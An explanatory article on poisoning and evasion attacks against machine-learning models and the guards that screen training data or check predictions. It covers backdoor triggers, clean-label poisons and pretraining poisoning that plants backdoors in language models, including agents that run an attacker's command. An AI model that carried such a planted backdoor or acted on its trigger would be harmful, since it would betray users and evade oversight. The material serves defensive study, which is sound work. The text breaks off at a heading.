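# Guard agents that screen training data and check predictions in machine learning

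## Manipulated data and the two points where it can be stopped

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit the examples, and the trained model then makes predictions about new inputs. An attacker can interfere at either stage. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training samples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Evasion means altering an input at the moment of prediction (inference) so that an untampered model gets it wrong.

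A guard agent is an automated component that inspects data or predictions, decides whether to accept, reject or escalate them, and acts on that decision. A training-data guard removes suspicious samples before training, and a prediction guard checks a model's output before anyone relies on it.

Poisoning and evasion attacks are both older than the current generation of AI. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists work from 2004 on evading spam filters. Poisoning also happens outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users. It also cites an industry survey in which poisoning was the largest concern about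 deployed machine learning.

### One classifier from collection to use

A developer might build a small classifier that sorts photographs of road signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The developer collects a few thousand photographs from the web, pays people to label them, and sets some of the labelled photographs aside. The developer then trains a model on the rest and measures its accuracy on the ones set aside. If the accuracy is high enough, the developer installs the model in a car. The car's camera supplies a new image, the model returns a probability for each class, and the car's software brakes if "stop" has the highest probability.

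An attacker can interfere at nearly every step. Anyone can publish a photograph online for a collecting program to pick up. Some large image collections are distributed only as lists of web links, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker can buy expired domains on these lists and change what they serve. A labeller can enter wrong labels. If the developer outsources the training, the contractor can do anything to the data and the parameters as long as the returned model passes the accuracy check. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that change the stored parameters after training, some of which need to flip only a single bit. Once the car is on the road, anyone can change what its camera records by placing a sticker in view.

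The training-data guard belongs between labelling and training, and the prediction guard belongs between the model's output and the brakes. A dishonest contractor or a flipped bit does its damage after the first guard has finished, so only the second can catch it.

### Four kinds of attack

In label flipping, the attacker changes labels and leaves the images alone. If enough photographs of stop signs are labelled "speed limit", the model's boundary between the two classes shifts, and real stop signs fall on the wrong side. Flipping labels at random is a weak attack. Cinà and colleagues explain that finding the most damaging set to flip is computationally intractable in general, so attackers use heuristics. Ruining a whole model this way may require flipping labels in a large share of the training set, according to NIST, and the drop in accuracy then usually shows up in routine performance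 figures.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that activates only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built one into a road-sign detector. To a US collection of 8,612 images they added copies of signs bearing a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and they relabelled the stop signs among these copies as speed limits. The trained detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an untampered detector, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have accepted it. The team also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

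Clean-label poisoning gives every manipulated sample a label that looks correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked a classifier that told dogs from fish. The attacker chooses a target image $t$ that the model should get wrong and a base image $b$ from the other class, then searches for a poison image $p$:

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2$$

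Here $f(x)$ is the representation of $x$, the vector of numbers that encodes the image inside the model. The first term pulls the poison's representation towards the target's. The second term keeps the poison looking like the base, so that an honest labeller gives it the base's label, and $\beta$ sets how closely. The model moves its boundary as it learns to give the poison that label, and the nearby target also ends up on the base's side, where it is misclassified.

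Shafahi and colleagues added one poison image to 1,800 clean ones, and the attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%. The conditions favoured the attacker because only the model's last layer was retrained, and it had more adjustable weights than there were training images. When they retrained every layer on a different task, they needed about 50 poison images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

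Evasion attacks do not change the training data. In one of NIST's examples, black and white stickers on road signs made a classifier misread the signs. The stickers look much like the Post-it in the backdoor attack, but the Post-it works because the model learned to respond to it during training, so the attacker could have picked almost any pattern. An evasion attacker has to find a pattern that a model without a backdoor already misreads. The search need not be sophisticated. In a sample of 4,600 inputs that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 evasion attempts, which relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

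### Which guard can detect which attack

A guard can find a manipulation only where the manipulation leaves a trace.

| Attack | Trace in the training data | Trace in the input at prediction | Guard that can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Wrong label | None | Training-data guard |
| Clean-label poisoning of one target | Odd representation under a plausible label | None | Training-data guard |
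| Backdoor from poisoned data | Samples with the trigger | The trigger | Both |
| Backdoor from a contractor or altered parameters | None in the data the developer holds | The trigger | Prediction guard |
| Evasion | None | The altered input | Prediction guard |

According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Both guards therefore have a chance to stop them, one by screening the training data and the other by checking predictions. Screening is impossible if the developer never holds the data, because nobody can clean a training set that somebody else controls (*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, 2022).

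Clean-label poisoning is the hardest attack for a training-data guard to catch, because a person who checked the labels one by one would pass every sample. The target image that arrives later is an ordinary photograph. Clean-label backdoors also exist, but they use a trigger that the prediction guard can look for.

The table covers traces of manipulation, but a prediction guard can also check the prediction itself without examining the input. If a map records a stop sign at a junction and the model predicts a speed limit sign, the conflict is reason enough to distrust the prediction, whether the cause was a flipped label, a clean-label poison or an ordinary error.

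### What makes a component a guard agent

A guard agent has four parts. Its input is a training sample, or a prediction together with whatever led to it. Its score measures how suspicious that input is. Its decision rule turns the score into a verdict, often by comparing it with a threshold. Its action is to delete the sample, withhold the prediction or pass the case to a person. A dashboard that only plots suspicion scores is not a guard agent, because it has no decision rule and takes no action.

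Very simple programs meet this definition. For example, a program might measure how far each stop-sign photograph's representation lies from the average representation of all stop-sign photographs, and drop the farthest 2%. This is a fixed statistical test, and the only judgement involved is the choice of 2%.

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model with tools to supervise other language-model agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by calling software. The guard receives written safety rules, the user's request, and a log of what the supervised agent proposes to do. It retrieves similar past cases from a memory, drafts a plan for checking the rules, turns the plan into code and runs it. It outputs 0 to allow the proposed action or 1 to deny it, with reasons for a denial. The guard judged more than 98% of cases correctly in a test of access to hospital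 records and more than 83% in a test of rules for web shopping and booking. Those tests contained rule violations, such as a user without a driving licence trying to rent a car, but no poisoned data or disguised inputs, so the scores are little evidence of protection against manipulation.

"Guard agent" is not a standard term. Xiang and colleagues mean by it a language-model agent that guards another agent, which is much narrower than the definition above. Most of the relevant research appears under other names:

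- Cinà and colleagues write of "training data sanitization" and "test data sanitization", two of their six families of defence. The other four change the training procedure or work on the model itself.
- NIST also uses "training data sanitization". Data filtering and poison filtering are common names for the same job.
- Abbasi and colleagues group checks on incoming inputs under "inference-time defenses".
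- *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) uses "pre-training guardrails" for methods that find poisoned data before a model learns from it.
- *Landseer* (2026), a system for combining defences, sorts them by stage. It calls changes to the dataset "pre-training techniques" and lists input filtering and output post-processing separately.

"Pre-training" causes the most confusion, because in some of these works it means "before any training", while for language models it means the first and largest phase of training.

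### Counting what a guard achieves

Five measures recur throughout this literature, and an invented example can define them. In the example, an attacker has poisoned 40 of 1,000 training images, a poisoning rate of 4%. A guard screens all 1,000 images, and the developer trains a model on the ones it keeps, then tests the model on new images with and without the trigger.

| Items | Total | Outcome | Count |
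|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training images | 40 | Guard flags them | 36 |
| Clean training images | 960 | Guard flags them | 24 |
| Test images with the trigger | 200 | Model gives the attacker's class | 30 |
| Test images without the trigger | 500 | Model gives the correct class | 470 |

- Recall is the share of manipulated items that the guard catches: 36/40, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags: 24/960, or 2.5%.
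- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are manipulated: 36/60, or 60%. It depends on how common attacks are as well as on the guard, and sinks when they are rare.
- The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the output the attacker wants: 30/200, or 15%.
- Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has manipulated: 470/500, or 94%.

Recall, precision and the false positive rate describe the guard, while attack success rate and clean accuracy describe the resulting model. A guard can score well even when the model does not. The guard in the example missed four images, and if four are enough to plant the backdoor, its 90% recall did very little to protect the model.

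### How little poison is enough

Research on poisoning language models used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Under that assumption, large models are comparatively safe because planting even 0.1% of their data is impractical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to create a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

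The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. In fine-tuning, the later and much smaller phase in which developers adapt a model to a task, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also barely changed the attack's success.

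For a training-data guard, the number of poisoned documents left over matters more than the percentage removed. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents to get through and the guard catches 90% of the poison regardless of its form, the attacker has to plant 2,500. If the guard catches 99%, the attacker has to plant 25,000.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether such backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product, which Souly and colleagues had not tested. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data, in three further stages, to operate a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine, a more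 dangerous behaviour than the one Souly and colleagues studied.

The backdoor survived. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string that the attacker must place in something the agent reads, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. These rates are generous because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their benchmark scores stayed within a point of an unpoisoned model's, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

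The attack was much less successful at lower poisoning rates. In single training runs of the largest model with the rare trigger, the success rate was 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Even the lowest poisoning rate meant 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiments. Although 250 documents are enough to create a crude backdoor in a raw model, nobody has yet shown that they are enough to hijack a finished agent.

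It is also unclear whether larger models retain more of the effect of poisoned data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse. They planted a preference for one brand over its rival in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. A general preference may be easier to overwrite than a response that stays hidden until its trigger appears, because clean training rarely affects the hidden response. The two studies also measured success differently, and neither tested a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

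Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text reaches a training set, using simulated comments on web pages. About 3.4% of crawled pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the usual filters for language and quality. Combined, these rates give a success rate of 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. The filters removed most of the planted comments only because they remove most pages with comments. Genuine comments passed at 7.2%, only slightly more often than planted ones.

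Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter on training data would need near-perfect recall, and they consider checking the agent's actions the more practical defence. Whatever the trigger looks like, the malicious command has to appear before it can run, so a prediction guard can stop it before it runs.

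## Scoring training samples by how they differ from their class

The oldest training-data guards give every sample a suspicion score and drop the samples that score highest. This method rests on the assumption that an effective poison has to differ from the clean samples in its class, because a poison identical to them would barely change what the model learns. Most of these guards fit a scheme that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) described in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The guard summarises the whole training set, for example by averaging each class. It then scores each sample against that summary, deletes a fixed share of each class (5% in their experiments) and passes the rest on to training. Because the poison is part of the data being summarised, an attacker can shift the summary that samples are scored against.

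### Distances and neighbours

The simplest score is a sample's distance from the centre of its class:

$$s(x, y) = \|x - \mu_y\|$$

Here $x$ is the vector of numbers that describes the sample, $y$ is its label, and $\mu_y$ is the average of all samples with that label. A stop sign labeled "speed limit" should lie far from the average speed-limit sign. The defender has to guess how much data to delete but doesn't need trusted clean data. If the samples are emails described by word counts, the defender doesn't need a trained model either. For photographs, raw pixels vary so much between pictures that the guard has to compare representations that a network has already learned.

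Distance from the centre counts every direction equally, including those irrelevant to the classification. Koh and colleagues also describe a "slab" score, which counts only displacement along the line between two class centres, and a loss score, which involves training a model on all the data and dropping the samples it fits worst. The loss score works for flipped labels, but in a backdoor attack it can rank the poisoned samples as the least suspicious, because networks often learn a trigger early and fit those samples unusually well. Anti-Backdoor Learning, one of the methods that Abbasi and colleagues review, therefore treats a low loss early in training as suspicious.

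Other guards compare a sample with its nearest neighbours instead of the whole class. One such guard might drop every sample whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. An attacker can defeat it by placing several poisoned samples close together. Koh and colleagues used this and related ideas to build attacks that evaded all the distance, loss and neighbour scores they tested.

A guard can also use the labels of a sample's nearest neighbours. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes changing a sample's label if enough of these neighbours have a different one. If nine of the ten photographs nearest to a photograph labelled "speed limit" are labelled "stop", the guard relabels it "stop". This works best far from the boundary between the classes, where an aggressive attacker is likely to flip labels. Near the boundary, where the classes overlap, the guard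 also changes some correct labels.

The same check can catch clean-label poisons if the guard applies it to representations. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes such a defence, deep k-nearest neighbours, against the attack that Shafahi and colleagues used on the dog and fish classifier. That attack places each poison's representation among samples of the other class, so the neighbours' labels differ from the poison's own. But if the attacker plants enough poisons around one target, each poison's nearest neighbours are other poisons with the same label, and the check misses them.

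Recent work has explored alternatives to deleting suspicious samples. In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) combine a sample's distance from the class centre, distance from its neighbours and closeness to the class boundary into a risk value. They keep every sample, because deletion would also remove harmless samples flagged by mistake, and train several models on separate parts of the data. The most successful variant assigns all the riskiest samples to one model, which the others can outvote.

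On a spam dataset with 2% to 11% of the data poisoned by label flipping, this variant raised the share of spam detected by an average of only 2 percentage points over a single undefended model. Assigning samples to models without regard to risk gained 1.4 points. On a dataset of molecules, the scheme lowered the share of the target class detected from 79.3% to 72.2%, even when Bena and colleagues supplied a perfect list of the poisoned samples. The poisoned samples lay in a few regions of the data, and moving them left the models with too few examples from those regions. The cut-offs for the risk values also differed between the two attacks tested, and a defender would not know in advance which attack to tune for.

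### Rejection on negative impact

A sample's distance from its class is only an indirect measure of harm, because a rare but genuine sample may lie far from its class and a damaging one may lie close to it. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured harm directly by training with and without each sample, a method they called reject on negative impact.

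They developed it for SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns which words are typical of spam. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam containing a huge list of ordinary words. After training on these messages, the filter treats the words as signs of spam and sends legitimate mail that contains them to the spam folder. When 1% of the training messages were attacks built from a list of words common in online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

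To check a candidate message, the guard takes these steps:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more validation messages the filter gets wrong when its training includes the candidate.
4. Repeat with new draws, five in all, and average the counts.
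5. Reject the candidate if the average harm is above a threshold.

Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, 15 times each. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two numbers caught every attack without a false alarm. Only about 25 of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, so a single attack message made the filter misclassify more than a quarter of them. The tiny training set explains both this effect and the apparent damage from harmless spam, because one message in 21 has far more influence than one in 10,000.

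The defender does not need a finished model or an estimate of the poisoning rate. However, the method has two requirements that cause problems. The validation data must resemble what the attacker wants to damage, and the learning algorithm must use little enough compute to run repeatedly.

The guard can detect only damage that shows up in the validation data. Nelson and colleagues found that it could not tell ordinary spam from focused attacks, in which the attacker fills spam with words expected in one future message, such as a competitor's bid. It also misses backdoors, because the defender has no validation samples with the trigger. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a variant that measures the effect on one chosen target, but notes that poisoned samples can evade both versions if each does little harm alone and they work only in combination.

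The method requires too much computation for large neural networks. At five training runs per candidate, a set of 50,000 images would require at least 250,000 runs. A network trained on 20 images would also learn too little for the comparison to be very informative. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) also criticises the method for not specifying how to draw the random subsets, a choice that affects both precision and recall.

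### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked at how a network arrives at a label. They did not measure harm because that would take too much computation and require the trigger, which the defender doesn't have. A network labels a genuine speed-limit sign correctly because it detects the features of a speed-limit sign, but it gives a poisoned stop sign the same label because it detects the features of a stop sign plus a Post-it. This difference should appear in the network's activations, the values that its internal units take for a given input.

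1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Separate the records by label, and compress each to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and then moves the centres until they settle.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

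The last step is difficult because k-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The one that takes the least computation compares cluster sizes. A clean class should split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison should split 15 to 85. Another uses the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. Exclusionary reclassification takes the most computation. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify that cluster. The network should classify genuine speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs and poisoned stop signs as stop signs.

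Chen and colleagues mixed 30% poison into a class of assorted warning signs, and only the reclassification test clearly detected it. The class split into clusters of 29% and 71%, but some clean classes of handwritten digits had split 30 to 70. Its silhouette score was 0.09 with and without the poison. Reclassification divides the number of samples in a cluster that keep their label by the number that move to the most common other class. Across all ten classes examined, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

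When 10% of each digit class was poison, the clusters separated poisoned from genuine images with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also worked on film reviews, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse", added to the end of positive reviews that were labelled negative. The smaller cluster contained 479 reviews, and its most typical words included "good", "fun" and the signature, so a person could quickly confirm the finding.

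Activation clustering needs a network trained on the poisoned data, but no trusted clean set. The size test also needs an upper limit on the poisoning rate, and a clean set helps to calibrate the silhouette score. The method depends on poisoned and genuine samples producing clearly different activations. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* reports that the activations do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a small colour photograph. Chen and colleagues also used a lot of poison in their experiments, at least 10% of the target class. On the road signs, they could not plant a working backdoor with less.

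### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, did not divide each class into groups. They looked for a single direction in which the poison sticks out. If $R(x_i)$ is the representation of sample $i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average representation of its class, the score is

$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \big)^2$$

The vector $v$ is the top singular vector of the class's centred representations, the direction in which they vary most. A sample's score is therefore its squared distance from the class average along that direction. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, scores each class separately, and removes the samples with the highest scores. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times an upper limit on the number of poisons. The defender then trains a new network from scratch. The method needs no clean data, but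 it needs the trained network and the upper limit.

In a small example, six images have the label "speed limit", and each image's representation has two coordinates. Images A to E show genuine speed limit signs, and image P shows a stop sign with a trigger.

| Point | Coordinates | Score | Score if P moves to (0, 2) | Score if A to E spread out sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 1) | 0 | 4 | 16 |
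| B | (−1, −1) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (1, −1) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| E | (2, 1) | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| P (poison) | (0, 6) | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the six points is (0, 1). Subtracting it gives A (−2, 0), B (−1, −2), C (0, −1), D (1, −2), E (2, 0) and P (0, 5). The squared horizontal coordinates add up to 10 and the squared vertical coordinates to 34. The products of the horizontal and vertical coordinates add up to zero, so the direction of greatest variation is the axis with the larger sum, which is the vertical one. So $v = (0, 1)$, and each point's score is the square of its centred vertical coordinate. P scores 25 and no other point scores above 4, so the guard deletes P.

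Now suppose the attacker finds a poison P whose representation lies at (0, 2). The average moves to (0, 1/3), and the squared vertical distances from it add up to 7.3. The horizontal sum is still 10, so $v$ now lies along the horizontal axis. P's horizontal coordinate is zero, so it gets the lowest possible score. The guard deletes A or E, both genuine, and trains on P.

The score can also fail without any effort by the attacker. If P stays at (0, 6) but the genuine points have twice the horizontal spread, the horizontal sum rises to 40, more than the vertical 34. P again scores zero, although it is still the point farthest from the centre, so plain distance would have caught it. In a real network, however, representations have far more coordinates, and ordinary variation in all of them adds up and makes distance a less clear signal. Tran and colleagues found that the lengths of poisoned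 and clean representations overlapped substantially, while the spectral scores separated them clearly.

The general rule behind both failures is short. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a class is poison, and the average poison lies at distance $d$ from the average clean sample, the poison adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance of the class along the line between them. The top singular vector points towards the poison only if this addition outweighs the natural variation in other directions. Tran and colleagues proved a sufficient condition,

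$$d^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance that either group has in any direction. When it holds, some threshold on the score leaves less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisons below it. At 5% poison, the condition requires a distance of about 11 standard deviations, and at 0.5% about 35. Rare poison is therefore harder to find. If an attack needs the same number of poisons however large the training set is, as Souly and colleagues found for a simple backdoor in language models, the signature fades as the training set grows.

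Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, with a single coloured pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In most runs the guard removed all the poisons or all but a few. In its worst run, 57 of 250 poisons remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the poisons. The guard missed the most poisons where the backdoor had been weakest. It left 24 in a run where the attack had succeeded 83.3% of the time, and none where it had succeeded 99.8% of the time. This fits the theory, since a network that has hardly learned the trigger is less likely to represent the poisoned images differently.

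Natural variety within a class caused less trouble than the example might suggest. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to increase the variety, and the guard still missed at most six poisoned samples in any run.

This recall comes with many false alarms. The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so with an upper limit of 250 poisons, the guard removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. It deletes 3,750 images to remove at most 250 poisons, a precision of at most 6.7% and a false positive rate of at least 7%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 92% and 93%, because each class has thousands of similar images. Filtering could do more harm where rare cases matter, since outlier filters can select harmless outliers, as *Measuring the Effect of Training Data* points out.

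Later work makes the score depend less on the natural shape of the class. SPECTRE, which Abbasi and colleagues describe as a successor, estimates the average and covariance of the clean data with methods that a minority of poisons cannot easily distort. It then rescales the representations so that clean data vary equally in every direction. In the example with the wide class, dividing by the clean variance would give P a squared vertical coordinate of 45, compared with at most 1.25 for a genuine point. The poison at (0, 2) would get 5, so it would also be exposed. A poison at (0, 1) would score the same as A and E, because it lies within the natural spread of the class.

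In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, because the clean-label attack had placed them among the target class's own representations. The method is still used against cruder attacks. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code, where attacks succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

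### Reconstructing a faint trigger

A guard that knew the trigger could search the training images for it. In *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) try to recover the trigger from the poisoned data. They study triggers that the attacker blends into the image. At 100% opacity the trigger replaces the pixels beneath it, as in BadNets, and at 10% it is barely visible.

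Their guard works in seven stages:

1. Train a very small network on the suspect data. It can learn a simple trigger but learns the real classes poorly, so the images it classifies correctly with the most confidence are probably poisoned. Take the top 20 in each class.
2. Find the pixel that most influences those 20 predictions. Compare its influence there with its influence on the images that got the lowest confidence. If a statistical test finds no difference, treat the class as clean.
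3. In each remaining class, keep the pixels that have a strong influence and also vary little across the 20 images. Together they form a candidate trigger.
4. Paste the candidate onto images from other classes, and discard it if the small network rarely switches to the suspect class.
5. Train a detector to recognise the candidate at random opacities.
6. Run the detector over the whole training set and flag the matches.
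7. Train a clean model with the flagged images identified as poison.

To make the guard depend less on one network, Aseervatham and colleagues run the first four stages with three small networks and treat a class as poisoned if any of them yields a trigger. The defender needs neither clean data nor an existing model, and gets a picture of the trigger that a person can inspect.

Variance can reveal a fixed trigger because the trigger puts the same pattern in the same place every time, while the rest of the picture changes. If a pixel has value $x$ and the trigger has value $p$, blending at opacity $\alpha$ produces $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha p$. Since $p$ is constant, the pixel's variance across images is multiplied by $(1-\alpha)^2$. An opaque trigger removes all the variance, but a trigger at 10% opacity leaves 81% of it, so the pixel looks almost like any other.

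Aseervatham and colleagues ran 80 experiments on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. The attacker poisoned either one class or all of them. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high.

| Opacity of trigger | Variance remaining | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-10, all classes | Tiny ImageNet, one class | Tiny ImageNet, all classes |
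|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 99.3% | 93.6% | 99.0% | 66.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 98.7% | 91.7% | 98.1% | 42.6% |
| 20% | 64% | 96.9% | 72.1% | 93.6% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 81% | 93.3% | 56.2% | 83.1% | 0.0% |

The scores fall as the trigger becomes fainter, and they fall fastest when the attacker poisons every class. In that case, each class in Tiny ImageNet contains only about 50 poisoned images, and the trigger is in a different place for each class. An attack on a single class is far easier to find because that class contains about 10,000 poisoned images.

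The guard averaged 78.7% over all 80 experiments, compared with 62.5% for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 55.4% for SCAn, a later clustering method that fits two overlapping bell-shaped distributions to the activations. SCAn was nearly perfect on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned one class with an opaque trigger, but failed almost completely when the attacker poisoned every class, even though it had ten clean images per class.

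Every experiment used a poisoning rate of 10%, or 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues had planted working backdoors with 250 poisoned images in the same dataset. With so few, the 20 most confident images in a class might no longer be mostly poisoned, and all later stages depend on those 20. The guard is also designed for a fixed trigger, so it does not cover attacks that vary the trigger's position or generate a different trigger for each image.

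### Screening files for a malware detector

All of these guards inspect a training set once. Antivirus companies must constantly retrain their detectors on new files, and an attacker can add poisoned files to them. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) tested a guard that screens files as they arrive.

The attacker starts with working malware and adds material from harmless programs, either entries from their lists of imported functions or whole sections of their files. The malware still works, but a stand-in detector that the attacker has trained on public data is more likely to classify it as harmless. If the company's system also classifies the file as harmless and stores it with that label, the next version of the detector is trained on the wrong label. When the modified files entered the training set with the correct label,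 the detector's performance remained stable.

The smallest change to the poisoned files reduced detection the most. Before the attack, the detector caught 94.7% of malware. Files with two added imports, at a poisoning rate of 2.85%, reduced this to 86.0%. Files with eight added imports and eight added sections reduced it only to 93.1%, although there were more than twice as many of them. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly modified files lie closer to the detector's decision boundary.

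A company might recover much of the detection lost to the attack with two imports by resetting the detector's threshold on trusted files. After the attack, the detector still ranked malware above harmless files almost as well as before. The area under the ROC curve, the standard measure of ranking quality, fell too little to change its rounded value of 0.992. However, the score needed to call a file malware rose from 0.60 to 0.79. The false positive rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%, as expected with a stricter threshold.

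The guard consists of three models. One examines the frequencies of a file's bytes, another its text strings and libraries, and the third its structure. A file enters the training set only if all three agree on its label, and the company can send the remaining files to an analyst. The guard needs trustworthy labelled files to train the three models, and Dolejš and colleagues set aside a fifth of their data for that purpose. It does not need the company's detector or an estimate of the poisoning rate.

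The guard stopped 95.6% of the heavily modified poisoned files, which did little damage, and kept 84.5% of the clean files. Dolejš and colleagues describe added imports as highly detectable too, but the 95.6% does not cover the most damaging attack. Of the guard's three models, the structural model alone stopped 94.2%, so the other two added only 1.4 percentage points. The byte-frequency model stopped 25.0% of the poisoned files and, in a separate test, wrongly flagged 17.6% of harmless files, which suggests that it accounts for many of the clean files that the guard rejected.

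At that rate, if 100,000 clean files arrived each day, 15,500 would go to analysts or be discarded. The experiment used 12,500 files and one round of retraining, but an attacker on a live feed can try again before every round.

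## Filtering by the influence a poison needs

Filters that rely on distance, clusters or spectral signatures fail when an attacker makes the poisons resemble clean samples. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argued that no filter can separate poisons from clean samples without an assumption about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just another feature of the images. They pasted hats onto correctly labelled photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large standard image collection, and a model trained on the altered collection was more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture. Sometimes an attacker can use a feature that is already in the data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the original ImageNet answer "tennis ball".

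Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model's predictions. An attacker cannot easily get around this assumption, since a trigger with a weak effect is of little use. But to measure the effects, they trained 100,000 models per experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. In one experiment, deleting the 10% of images with the highest scores and retraining raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 19.9% to 85.1%, while spectral signatures raised it only to 31.0%.

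*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from what an attack needs to succeed, but its filter trains no models. It screens datasets of images paired with text, such as captions or answers to questions, before a developer trains on them.

### Why a poison set cannot hide completely

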